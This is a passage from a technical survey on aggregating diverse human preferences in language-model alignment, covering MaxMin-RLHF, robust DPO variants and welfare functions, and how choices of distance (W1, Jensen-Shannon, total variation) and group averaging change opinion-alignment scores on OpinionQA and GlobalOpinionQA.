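Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied this rule to language models. Their method first sorts annotators into groups that nobody has labelled. It needs only a record of which annotator made each comparison:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every annotator to the reward model that makes that annotator's choices most likely.
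3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The policy is then trained to maximize

smallest average reward of any group − β × KL(policy || reference)

At each step, the training program calculates each group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to increase the reward of the group with the lowest average. When a different group has the lowest average, training switches to that group.

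Chakraborty and colleagues justify the extra reward models with an "impossibility result" about training on a single pooled reward. They define a group's alignment gap as the highest value its own RLHF objective can reach minus the value the pooled policy achieves on that objective. The gap is at least a constant times ε(1 − η)/β², where η is the group's share of the comparisons and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are (with two groups, ε is the total variation between them). This lower bound is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. The proof sketch suggests that ε(1 − η) should be squared, which would weaken the bound but not change this pattern.

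The theorem proves less than its name implies. By the identity that gave the RLHF optimum π*, a group's gap is exactly

β × KL(policy || the group's own best policy)

If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can have a gap of zero for both, however many reward models the developer trains. Max-min only changes how the loss is divided between them. For groups A and B, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, each group's best policy is its own distribution. The policy trained on the pooled reward, (0.55, 0.26, 0.19), has a gap of 0.46 for A and 1.19 for B. The policy that makes the larger gap as small as possible has a gap of 0.80 for both.

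### The original experiments and a later test

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences are easy to satisfy together, unlike those of A and B.

The larger experiments used the open model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators with different tastes. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the figures were 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance.

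The next table shows how often each trained model beat the original model, according to GPT-4, for three pairs of groups. The second figure in each cell is for the group that was the minority in the unequal data.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
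| One reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The gap between the first and last rows is large, but the method's grouping step learned from equal numbers of users in each group. The middle row is therefore the fairer comparison, and in that comparison the second group gains two to eight points. With only 50 test prompts, chance could explain differences of that size. The grouping step sorted every user correctly after four rounds, but sorting 60 training users into two balanced groups is an easy task.

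A later test was less favourable. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and measured how often the trained model beat the untrained one on each objective. The max-min problem is the same for three qualities as for three groups of people. The table shows each method's result on its worst objective. Reward Soups averages three separately trained models without identifying the worst objective.

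| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF did no better than plain averaging on its worst objective, helpfulness, which was worse than before training at both settings. MaxMin-RLHF used reward models from the internet, while the other methods trained directly on comparisons. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the training procedure than against the max-min rule, which MPO also follows.

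### Putting groups on one scale

Max-min compares rewards across groups, but comparisons within each group can't establish a common scale. If opinions follow the Plackett-Luce model, A's rewards for the three answers are (−0.11, −2.53, −3.91) and B's are (−3.00, −1.90, −0.22). Adding 4 to all of A's rewards would fit A's comparisons equally well. But A would then be better off than B whichever answer the model gave, so max-min would train the model for B alone.

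Wang and colleagues avoid this by shifting each group's rewards so that the group's best policy scores zero on its RLHF objective. Each group's objective then equals the negative of its alignment gap, and max-min training minimizes the largest reverse KL from the groups' best policies. They prove that the solution is a logarithmic pool of those policies. The developer can therefore train one policy per group in the usual way and combine them afterwards without further reinforcement learning, but all of these models have to be in memory at once.

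With the same shift, max-min also prevents the collapse that a small β normally causes. At β = 0.1, a policy trained on one pooled reward for A and B outputs "low" 99.9% of the time, while the max-min policy outputs "low" 57% of the time, "high" 42% and "middle" 1%. Using the shift is still a value judgement, because it treats being equally far from one's own best policy as equally bad for everyone.

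### The pool that minimizes the largest KL

A developer who has the groups' distributions can apply max-min to pooling as well, and choose the target q that makes the largest forward KL, KL(pᵢ || q), as small as possible. To find it, imagine an adversary who sets the groups' weights so as to make the developer's weighted loss as large as possible. The loss is convex in q and linear in the weights, so it makes no difference who moves first:

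min over q of [largest KL(pᵢ || q)] = max over weights w of [min over q of Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ || q)]

For any given weights, the best q is the linear pool, so the solution is also a linear pool, but its weights come from the adversary instead of the groups' sizes. Every group with a positive weight ends up with the same loss, since otherwise the adversary would shift weight to the group with the larger loss.

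The weights are 0.508 for A and 0.492 for B. The same reasoning with reverse KL gives a logarithmic pool with weights 0.478 and 0.522.

| Rule | Pool (low, middle, high) | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, 70/30 sum | (0.645, 0.101, 0.254) | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Forward KL, smallest maximum | (0.482, 0.114, 0.404) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Reverse KL, 70/30 sum | (0.707, 0.180, 0.113) | 0.17 | 1.68 |
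| Reverse KL, smallest maximum | (0.445, 0.248, 0.307) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The calculation doesn't use the groups' sizes, so the target would be the same if B were 3% of the population. Under total variation, many targets achieve the smallest possible maximum of 0.425, which is half the distance between the groups. The even mixture of A and B is one of them.

### An adversary who pays to reweight the population

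Max-min lets the adversary put all the weight on one group for free. A milder rule charges for moving the weights away from the groups' real shares. If wᵢ is group i's share, uᵢ its welfare and w′ the adversary's weights, then

welfare = min over w′ of [Σ w′ᵢ uᵢ + (1/θ) KL(w′ || w)]

A large θ makes reweighting cheap. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, prove that this minimum has a simple form:

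welfare = −(1/θ) ln Σ wᵢ exp(−θ uᵢ)

They also show that the adversary's best weights are proportional to wᵢ exp(−θuᵢ). This has the same form as the RLHF solution, but with the opposite sign in the exponent. RLHF multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), which favours high rewards, while the adversary multiplies each group's real share by exp(−θu), which favours low welfare. The penalty is a reverse KL in both cases, and 1/θ takes the place of β.

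Suppose that 70% of people get a welfare of 1 from the model and 30% get 0:

| θ | Adversary's weight on the 30% | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 30% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.24 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 0.06 |

As θ grows from zero, welfare moves from the average across groups towards the minimum. When θ is small, welfare is roughly the average minus θ/2 times the variance between groups. A developer who fears that the annotators don't represent the users, and measures the mismatch by KL, therefore ranks models exactly as someone averse to inequality would. The power-mean pools with negative α used the same formula, with θ = −α, to score each answer separately. Here it applies to each group's average over all the model's answers, so better answers can make up for a bad one within the same group.

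Exponential welfare is more practical than the Nash product because the developer doesn't need to know where zero welfare is. Adding the same constant to everyone's welfare adds that constant to the total and leaves the ranking of models unchanged. The developer still has to measure every group's welfare on a common scale, because adding a constant to only one group's welfare changes the ranking. θ, like β, has no meaning until the developer fixes the units of reward.

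Wienand and colleagues developed the formula to compare societies in which people's incomes depend on their parents' incomes, and they found that the welfare rankings depend heavily on θ. In the United States, income depended more on parents' income for people born in the 1960s than for those born in the 1950s. Yet at a low but plausible θ, welfare doesn't fall correspondingly. Few pairs of birth cohorts or regions keep the same welfare ranking even over a narrow range of θ. Two developers who both say they care about minorities could likewise rank the same models differently if they chose different values of θ.

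### Adversaries with other budgets

Instead of charging the adversary, a developer can set a budget: the adversary may choose any population within a fixed divergence of the observed one. Under total variation with a budget of ρ, the adversary takes a share ρ of the weight from the best-off people and gives it to the worst-off. Under chi-squared, with the real shares in the denominator, welfare is

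average − √(ρ × variance)

as long as no group's weight would become negative.

To compare them, suppose each budget is just large enough to raise a worst-off group from 30% of the weight to 40%. The same budgets then allow these weights for smaller groups:

| Group's real share | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| 1% | 11% | 4% | 3% |

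Total variation gives a 1% group eleven times its real weight, while KL gives it four times and chi-squared three times. A developer who worries that a small group is missing from the data might prefer total variation, but has a reason to prefer KL or chi-squared if the worry is that the group is a product of noise.

Under Wasserstein distance, the adversary can move more weight on the same budget when groups are closer together. If the cost of moving weight from A to B is the W1 distance between their answers, 1.63, a budget of 0.1 raises B's weight only from 30% to 36%. The adversary can also add imaginary people who resemble those surveyed, which KL and chi-squared rule out. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cost function encodes knowledge of the task, and that a bad choice can make a method fail. When there is no natural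 distance between groups, *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) treats all groups as one unit apart, which gives total variation.

### Robust training without group labels

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses such adversaries to modify DPO. Its adversaries reweight or alter individual comparisons instead of groups, so the developer doesn't need to know who made each comparison.

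The KL version, KLDPO, weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so a small τ concentrates training on the comparisons the model predicts worst. This is the adversary's formula from exponential welfare, with the loss in place of negative welfare and 1/τ in place of θ. The Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty for how sharply the loss changes when a comparison changes slightly.

Robustness may require more data. The proven error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, rather than the square root as in ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof would remove this difference.

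In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fear and tested it as the preferences shifted towards anger. DPO's performance fell sharply, while both robust versions stayed steady. They also trained Llama models on preferences from an automatic reward model and tested them on general benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO raised scores from 0.62 to as much as 0.75 for following instructions and from 0.03 to as much as 0.24 for mathematics, but the score for multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower.

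A weak baseline may explain most of these gains. Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO, using preferences from the same reward model, and it scored 0.75 on instructions and 0.20 on mathematics. The training details differed, but scores like these evidently don't require robust training. These benchmarks also don't measure how a minority fares.

Jian and Yang also measured accuracy for the worst of six groups when the groups' shares changed between training and testing. WDPO scored higher than DPO on one small model (78.9% against 76.2%) and lower on another (80.9% against 83.4%). Reweighting the groups within a total variation budget, with no other protection, gave almost the same accuracy as DPO (76.8% and 83.4%). On the first model, their full method, which also guards against reworded prompts and wrong labels, reached 81.7%. An algorithm formed the groups by clustering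 similar texts, so they may not correspond to people with different values.

### Tiny groups, noise and missing labels

Max-min can give a small group influence far out of proportion to its size. Suppose a third group, 1% of the population, joins A and B, and its members always give a fourth answer that nobody else gives. The pool with the smallest maximum forward KL then gives that answer 38% of the time. Under reverse KL, the rule can't choose between models, because every model has infinite divergence from at least one group.

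Defenders of the rule can reply that a group's small size is a poor reason to ignore serious harm to it. This is convincing when the group's loss is serious, but a large divergence doesn't show that it is. The 1% might be pranksters, or might hardly care about the question. Limiting the adversary partly addresses this, since the KL budget in the table above caps a 1% group's weight at 4%.

The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Splitting a group into two identical halves changes neither max-min nor exponential welfare, which is an advantage over giving every group equal weight. But splitting it into subgroups that differ can reveal one that is worse off, and if the developer keeps splitting until each group is one person, max-min optimizes for the unhappiest person in the data. The minimum rule is also easy to manipulate, as in the example of the labeler who controlled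 the pool at α = −∞.

Sampling noise can make a group look worse off than it is. Suppose that 70% of each of 20 groups approve of the model's answers, and the developer has 50 ratings from each group. By chance alone, the lowest measured approval will be around 58%, and a developer using max-min would focus on a group that is no worse off than the others.

KLDPO has the same problem with single comparisons. Suppose everyone agrees on the right answers, 5% of the labels are mistakes, and the model predicts the right answer with 95% confidence. At τ = 1, the mistaken labels get half the total weight. Xu and colleagues used τ between 0.005 and 0.1, which makes the weights far more sensitive to differences in loss.

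One defence is to train against an adversary that can flip up to a share ρ of the labels. Jian and Yang show that the loss is then lowest when the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.05, training therefore stops raising the model's confidence at 95%. This prevents overconfidence, but it treats a sincere minority view the same way as a mistaken label.

Finally, protecting groups requires some way to identify them, as an example from Zhong and colleagues shows. Half of the population gets 1 from the answer "low", ½ from "middle" and 0 from "high", and the other half gets the reverse. When their comparisons are pooled, every pair of answers splits 50/50, so a single reward model may favour "low" and leave half of the people with nothing. If the groups are known, max-min guarantees everyone ½ on average, whether the model always answers "middle" or answers "low"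 and "high" equally often.

MaxMin-RLHF can identify groups, but only if each annotator has made enough comparisons to reveal a pattern. KLDPO doesn't need groups, but it protects comparisons that are hard to predict, and these may not come from the people who are worst off.

### Choosing a degree of inequality aversion

A developer who thinks the average gives minorities too little weight and the minimum gives them too much can use a welfare function in between. The isoelastic family and exponential welfare both allow this, but they treat small minorities differently. Suppose 70% of people want only "low", 30% want only "high", and each person's welfare is the chance of getting the answer they want. Under isoelastic welfare, the best model sometimes outputs "high" for any α above zero, and at α = 1 (the Nash product) it outputs "low" 70% of the time. Under exponential welfare, the best model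 outputs only "low" until θ exceeds 0.85. It outputs "low" 92% of the time at θ = 1 and 58% at θ = 5.

Isoelastic welfare depends on ratios, so a fall from 2% to 1% matters as much as a fall from 80% to 40%. Exponential welfare depends on differences, so the first fall hardly matters compared with the second. Isoelastic welfare therefore suits a developer who wants no view to disappear, provided that zero welfare has a clear meaning.

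### Limits on harm

Another approach is to maximize average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* develops this for models that choose between two options, and measures each person's welfare relative to a coin toss. A minimum of zero means that nobody is worse off than if the model tossed a coin. This minimum can always be guaranteed, because tossing a coin meets it.

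The paper proves that the best model under a set of floors also maximizes a weighted sum, with extra weight for exactly the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Max-min is the special case in which the developer raises a common floor as high as possible. The method then picks a model with the highest average welfare among those that reach that floor.

A floor applies to a person's average welfare over all questions, so the model can compensate a minority on the questions where doing so lowers others' welfare least. Suppose 70% of people disagree with the other 30% on two equally common questions. On the first, getting their preferred option instead of the alternative is worth 3 to each person in the majority and 1 to each person in the minority. On the second, it is worth 1 and 2. A utilitarian model sides with the majority both times, which gives the majority a welfare of 1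 and the minority −0.75, for an average of 0.475. With a floor of zero, the model still sides with the majority on the first question but sides with the minority 75% of the time on the second. This raises the minority's welfare to 0 and lowers the average only to 0.44.

With only one question and equal stakes on both sides, a floor of zero would force a coin toss. Floors are therefore most useful when people care about different things.

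The paper tests its methods on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems (dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare) and language model responses. People differed mainly in how strongly they felt about kidney allocation and food donations, but they often wanted opposite things in the other two datasets. Among the 2,387 annotators of language model responses, some were worse off than under a coin toss whether the model followed the utilitarian sum, standard RLHF or a random dictatorship. Floors removed that harm, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of that loss was due to a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

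These results assume that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of features (15 for the language model responses). If the features leave out something that matters to a person, the AI model can meet the floor for that person's calculated welfare and still harm them.

### Guarantees for every group

Brodkey and colleagues compare each group's welfare with the most that any single fixed policy could give that group, rather than with other groups' welfare. A group that is hard to please then doesn't hold back the others, and nobody has to decide whether one group's welfare is higher than another's.

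The algorithm extends Nash learning to a list of groups that may overlap, such as women, parents and people over 60. It keeps one policy for each group and answers each user with a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates all of those policies. With enough data, every group on the list gets the distortion bound that ordinary Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

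The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so having many groups adds few comparisons by itself. But the number needed also grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. For the same accuracy, a smallest group of 1% requires 30 times as many users in total as one of 30%.

The first test used ratings of four coffees and grouped respondents by age, expertise, gender, children and place of work, with one more group containing everyone. Under the new method, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 under a policy that served the coffees at random. Learning from the whole population had therefore left some groups worse off than random choice. In a second test, with AI-generated ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue, the worst-served group's average distortion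 was 1.07 under the new method, 1.36 under Nash learning and 1.74 with random answers.

The improvement comes from giving different people different answers, so the developer must list the groups before training, and the system needs each user's group memberships when it replies. If everyone must get the same output, the developer still has to choose a floor or a degree of inequality aversion.

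## Choosing the distance that scores a model against survey data

Whichever rule a developer uses to protect groups, an auditor has to check how the trained model's answers compare with real opinions, usually by giving the model a survey that people have already answered. The auditor chooses how to measure the distance between the model's answers and people's answers on each question, and how to combine those distances. Either choice can determine which of two models looks better.

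Suppose people's answers are distributed (0.65, 0.10, 0.25), the rounded 70/30 blend of groups A and B. Model X's distribution is (0.75, 0.25, 0), so it never gives the third answer. Model Y's is (0.38, 0.10, 0.52), so it gives the third answer about twice as often as people do. The table adds two simple models for comparison. Lower figures mean a model is closer to the public.

| Model | Total variation | W1 | Jensen-Shannon | Forward KL |
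|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | **0.25** | **0.35** | 0.105 | infinite |
| Y | 0.27 | 0.54 | **0.042** | **0.17** |
| Random guessing | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.062 | 0.24 |
| Always "low" | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.140 | infinite |

All four measures rank the model that always outputs "low" last or tied for last, but the rest of the ranking depends on the measure. X is the best model under total variation and W1, and Y is the best under Jensen-Shannon and forward KL. Random guessing scores better than Y under W1 and better than X under Jensen-Shannon.

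X and Y misplace almost the same amount of probability, so choosing between them means deciding whose answers should be underrepresented. X never gives the answer held by a quarter of the public, while Y gives the majority's answer 38% of the time instead of 65%. An auditor who chooses W1 treats X's error as less serious than Y's, and choosing Jensen-Shannon implies the opposite judgment.

### Wasserstein distance in OpinionQA

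Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced a widely used score of this kind. Their test, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans between 2017 and 2021. They number the options on each question from 1 to N and calculate

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W1 / (N − 1)]

The largest possible W1 is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. X gets 0.825 and Y gets 0.73.

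They chose W1 because most survey answers have an order, which total variation and KL ignore.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, using the probability each model gave to each answer option's letter. All 60 demographic groups it examined were closer in opinion to the general population than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Models trained on human feedback tended to score lower than earlier ones. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%.

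A weak model that spreads its answers fairly evenly can score well without reflecting anyone's opinions. In the example above, random guessing scores 0.80, which is better than Y. This may explain why ada, a small early model from OpenAI, had the highest score of the nine models with every income group and every ideological group (between 0.79 and 0.83).

Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance and compare them separately. They also describe OpinionQA as a probe, not a benchmark for developers to optimize, because a model that exactly matched American opinion would also reproduce Americans' prejudices.

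### Who decides how far apart the answers are

As with pooling, using W1 means deciding how far apart the answers are. Numbering the options 1, 2, 3 and 4 is one such decision, because it makes every step equal.

One Pew question asks whether people strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose or strongly oppose limiting the number of Chinese students in the United States. Suppose one model matches the public except that it moves 30 percentage points from "somewhat support" to "strongly support". Another moves 20 points from "somewhat support" to "somewhat oppose". If neighboring answers are all one step apart, the models' distances from the public are 0.30 and 0.20, so the second model scores better. If crossing from support to opposition counts as two steps, the second model's distance rises to 0.40 and the first model scores better.

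Options such as "neither" or "about the same" also need a position. When one of them comes last in the list, Santurkar and colleagues place it at the average of the other options. On a question about whether men or women are better at working out compromises, "no difference" therefore lies halfway between the other two answers. If half the public says "men" and half says "women", a model that always says "no difference" is as close to the public by W1 as one that always says "men". By total variation, the "no difference" model gets the worst possible score, because nobody chose that answer.

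W1 also penalizes a model very little for replacing an extreme view with a moderate one. Suppose a quarter of the public chooses the last option on a scale, and a model replaces all of those answers with the option next to it but otherwise matches the public. The model's OpinionQA score is still 0.92 with four options and 0.97 with ten.

This leniency is reasonable when neighbouring options differ only in emphasis. Of two people with the same opinion, one may well choose "agree" and the other "strongly agree". The leniency is harder to justify for a question about whether abortion will be illegal except in certain cases or illegal with no exceptions, because those are different laws and people who want one may strongly object to the other.

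The answer options for some questions have no order. For example, the options for a Pew question about sex between unmarried adults are "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable", "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation". Numbering them in the order listed would put "acceptable" closer to "unacceptable" than to "not a moral issue".

Williams and colleagues use W1 for ordered questions and total variation for the 18 of their 193 questions that are unordered. When they average the two, the unordered questions tend to count for more, because W1 divided by its maximum can never exceed total variation. For example, moving 10% of the probability to a neighbouring option adds 0.03 to the distance on a four-point scale but 0.10 on an unordered question.

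### Jensen-Shannon distance in GlobalOpinionQA

An auditor can avoid the problem of spacing by choosing a measure that ignores order. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did this for a test called GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. For each country, they calculate

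similarity = average over questions of [1 − √JS]

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is called the Jensen-Shannon distance. They say that their method would work with other measures too.

The one Anthropic model tested gave answers most similar to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions that divided people, it gave the same answer almost every time. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it chose the economy with a probability of 1.35%. The share of people who chose the economy was 41% in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

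Telling the model to answer like someone from Russia brought it closer to Russian opinion overall, but sometimes through stereotypes. On the question about unmarried adults, its probability for "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 74%, although only about 31% of Russians give that answer. Its probability for "morally acceptable" was 0.5%, compared with 42% of Russians.

Taking the square root of the divergence can change which model scores best. Suppose one model answers two questions the way Y does, for a divergence of 0.042 on each. A second model matches the public perfectly on the first question and answers the other the way X does, for divergences of 0 and 0.105. The first model has the lower average divergence, at 0.042 against 0.053, but the second has the lower average distance, at 0.16 against 0.21. The root gives a lot of weight to the first small error on a question and less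 to further error, so it favours a model that concentrates its errors on a few questions.

Taking the square root also makes the loss of a very small view more visible. If a model drops a view held by 1% of the public and otherwise keeps the public's proportions, the divergence is only 0.003 but the distance is 0.06. The square root also magnifies sampling error in the survey in the same way.

Later papers have adopted the score with variations. *CultureBank* (2024) uses it to test models that have to answer as people from particular countries. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) calculates the distance with base-2 instead of natural logarithms, which raises its maximum from 0.83 to 1. This would lower X's similarity from 0.68 to 0.61. The 2026 paper also selects and processes the questions differently, and warns that its figures aren't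 comparable with other results on GlobalOpinionQA.

### Total variation, and what counts as the model's answer

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) uses total variation, averaged over questions and then over groups. It combines 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA with a survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to reproduce the answers of a particular group, such as Democrats or women.

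The benchmark also compares ways of finding out a model's distribution. An auditor can read off the probability that the model gives to each option, ask it to write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, or ask it to state the percentages directly. The choice made more difference than the choice of model:

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 simulated answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
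| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

GPT-4 was the best of these three models by stated percentages and the worst by option probabilities. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.363, which is better than every figure in the last column. In a simpler test, the researchers told models how biased a coin was and asked them to simulate a flip. The models could state the bias correctly, but their probabilities for heads and tails didn't match it.

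Meister and colleagues conclude that option probabilities underestimate how well models can represent a group. That is true if the purpose is to predict survey results. But an auditor who wants to know which views the public hears from a model needs the distribution of the answers it actually gives. A model can correctly estimate that 25% of people want "high" and still answer "low" every time, in which case its answers never include the minority's view.

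### Whether the choice of score changes the results

In recent audits that applied several scores to the same models, some conclusions depended on the score. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. It used the OpinionQA score, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities.

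By the OpinionQA score, Gemini-2.5-Flash represented people less well on religious questions (89.9%) than on others (94.6%). By the other two measures, it was slightly closer to the public on religious questions (by 0.018 and 0.019). An auditor could report either that the model has a problem with religion or that it doesn't, depending on the measure. One possible cause of the disagreement is the number of answer options. Moving 10% of the probability from one answer to another lowers the OpinionQA score by 0.10 on a yes-or-no question but by as little as 0.03 on a four-point scale, so a topic with shorter scales can look worse for that reason alone.

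The choice of score also affects how much asking questions in the local language appears to help. For Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.47 to 0.32, but the Hellinger distance only from 0.49 to 0.47.

Two other results in the same paper seem to conflict but probably don't. Llama 3.2 has an OpinionQA score of 0.95 in Taiwan, close to a perfect match, and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.81, close to the maximum of 1. These figures can't come from the same questions, because a divergence of 0.81 means that at least 81% of the probability has to move by at least one step, so even on a ten-point scale the OpinionQA score couldn't exceed 0.91. The high score presumably covers non-religious questions and the high divergence religious ones.

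*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) scored seven reward models, using W1 for ordered answers and Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered ones. Overall scores on the unordered data ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The differences in overall score may partly reflect the scale of the rewards, which affects how concentrated the probabilities are but not how the answers rank.

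A score can also respond only weakly to the problem an auditor most wants to detect. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents in a space of ten values, such as power and tradition, and compared them by W2. With their method, squared W2 is the squared distance between the two averages plus a term for the difference in spread. The averages accounted for about 92% of the gap between models and people, yet 11 of the 21 models described in detail varied less than the population of any country.

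In one dimension, a model that always gives the average opinion has a squared W2 equal to the variance of people's opinions. A model with exactly the right spread has a larger squared W2 if its average is off by more than one standard deviation. An auditor who relies on W2 could therefore prefer the model with no spread, and should report spread separately. However, how much errors in the average and the spread each contribute depends on the data. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), models repeated nine experiments on business decisions, and differences in spread were an important part of the Wasserstein distance.

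### Averaging over groups

After choosing a distance, the auditor must combine the results for different groups. This is a second choice of welfare function, and it can reverse the effect of the first. The table gives the OpinionQA scores of X and Y, all computed with the W1 distance. X scores 0.915 with group A and 0.25 with group B, while Y scores 0.49 and 0.695.

| How the auditor combines the groups | X | Y |
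|---|---|---|
| Merge everyone's answers, then score | **0.83** | 0.73 |
| Score each group, average by population | **0.72** | 0.55 |
| Score each group, average equally | 0.58 | **0.59** |
| Score each group, report the lowest | 0.25 | **0.49** |

Averaging the scores is the utilitarian rule, and reporting the lowest score is the max-min rule. An average weighted by population can almost completely hide a change in a small group's score. If the score for 1% of the population fell from 0.9 to zero, the average would fall by only 0.009.

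The scoring methods in the first two rows favor different models. If the auditor merges everyone's answers first, the 70/30 blend gets a perfect score. If the auditor scores each group and averages by population, the blend gets 0.66 and a model that copies A gets 0.76. The second result matches the earlier one for W1 as a pooling rule, where the majority group's distribution was the best compromise.

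The difference matters for international comparisons. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the OpinionQA score to 66 countries and suggested the average human distribution as an ideal for models. But the score uses W1, so a model could raise its average score across countries by moving away from that ideal.

Their results also show that an average can hide wide variation between countries. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models they tested, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States but only 0.786 for Egypt. These scores come from stated percentages, so they measure how well the models predict each country's opinions.

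The two rules sometimes agree in practice. Santurkar and colleagues report scores for nine models on five ideological groups, and ranking the models by their average score gives the same order as ranking them by their lowest. The scores varied more between models than between groups. However, the worst-served group was "very liberal" for ada and "very conservative" for text-davinci-003.

*CultureBank* reports the average score and how much scores vary between countries, and treats less variation as better balance. Variation alone is a poor guide, because a model that is equally bad for everyone would score as perfectly balanced. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average partly avoids this problem, and is the welfare function that the chi-squared adversary produced.

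A developer who trains a model to raise the lowest group score may only change which group scores lowest. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models how important God is, on a scale from 1 to 10, to people in 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the Polish model Bielik put 90% of its probability on 5, although 37% of those men chose 10.

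They then trained Bielik on other survey answers from its five worst-served groups. All five improved, and the distance fell by 16.8%. But the five worst-served groups, which had been American before training, were now groups of elderly Chinese people. The study also left out 9 of the 72 possible groups because fewer than ten people in each had answered the survey, so the lowest score is the lowest only among groups large enough to measure.

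### Averaging over questions

Averaging over questions also weights them, though the auditor rarely chooses the weights. OpinionQA has 85 questions on data and privacy and four on abortion. If every question counts equally, a model's answers on privacy affect its score about 21 times as much as its answers on abortion. The number of questions reflects what Pew wanted to study, not how much people care about each subject. A model can therefore score well by matching the public on the many questions where people largely agree, even if it doesn't reflect a minority's views on the few questions that matter most to that minority.

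An auditor could average within each topic first, or report the contested questions separately. When Santurkar and colleagues tested whether prompts could make a model represent a particular group, they similarly chose 500 questions on which groups often disagree. This gives disagreement more weight, but someone still has to decide which topics are distinct and whether to weight them equally.

### Matching each question separately

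A model can match the public's distribution of answers on every question and still produce combinations of answers that few people give. Suppose groups A and B each have the same distribution of answers on a second question as on the first, and the two answers are independent within each group. About 19% of the population then answers "high" both times, nearly all of them from B. A model that draws each answer separately from the 70/30 blend produces "high" both times only 6% of the time. It produces one "low" and one "high" 33% of the time, although only 5% of people answer that way.

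This model would get a perfect score on every measure described so far. But someone who asks it several questions may hear a combination of views that neither group holds. Members of B would rarely hear their whole position, even though the model gives each part of it as often as the public does.

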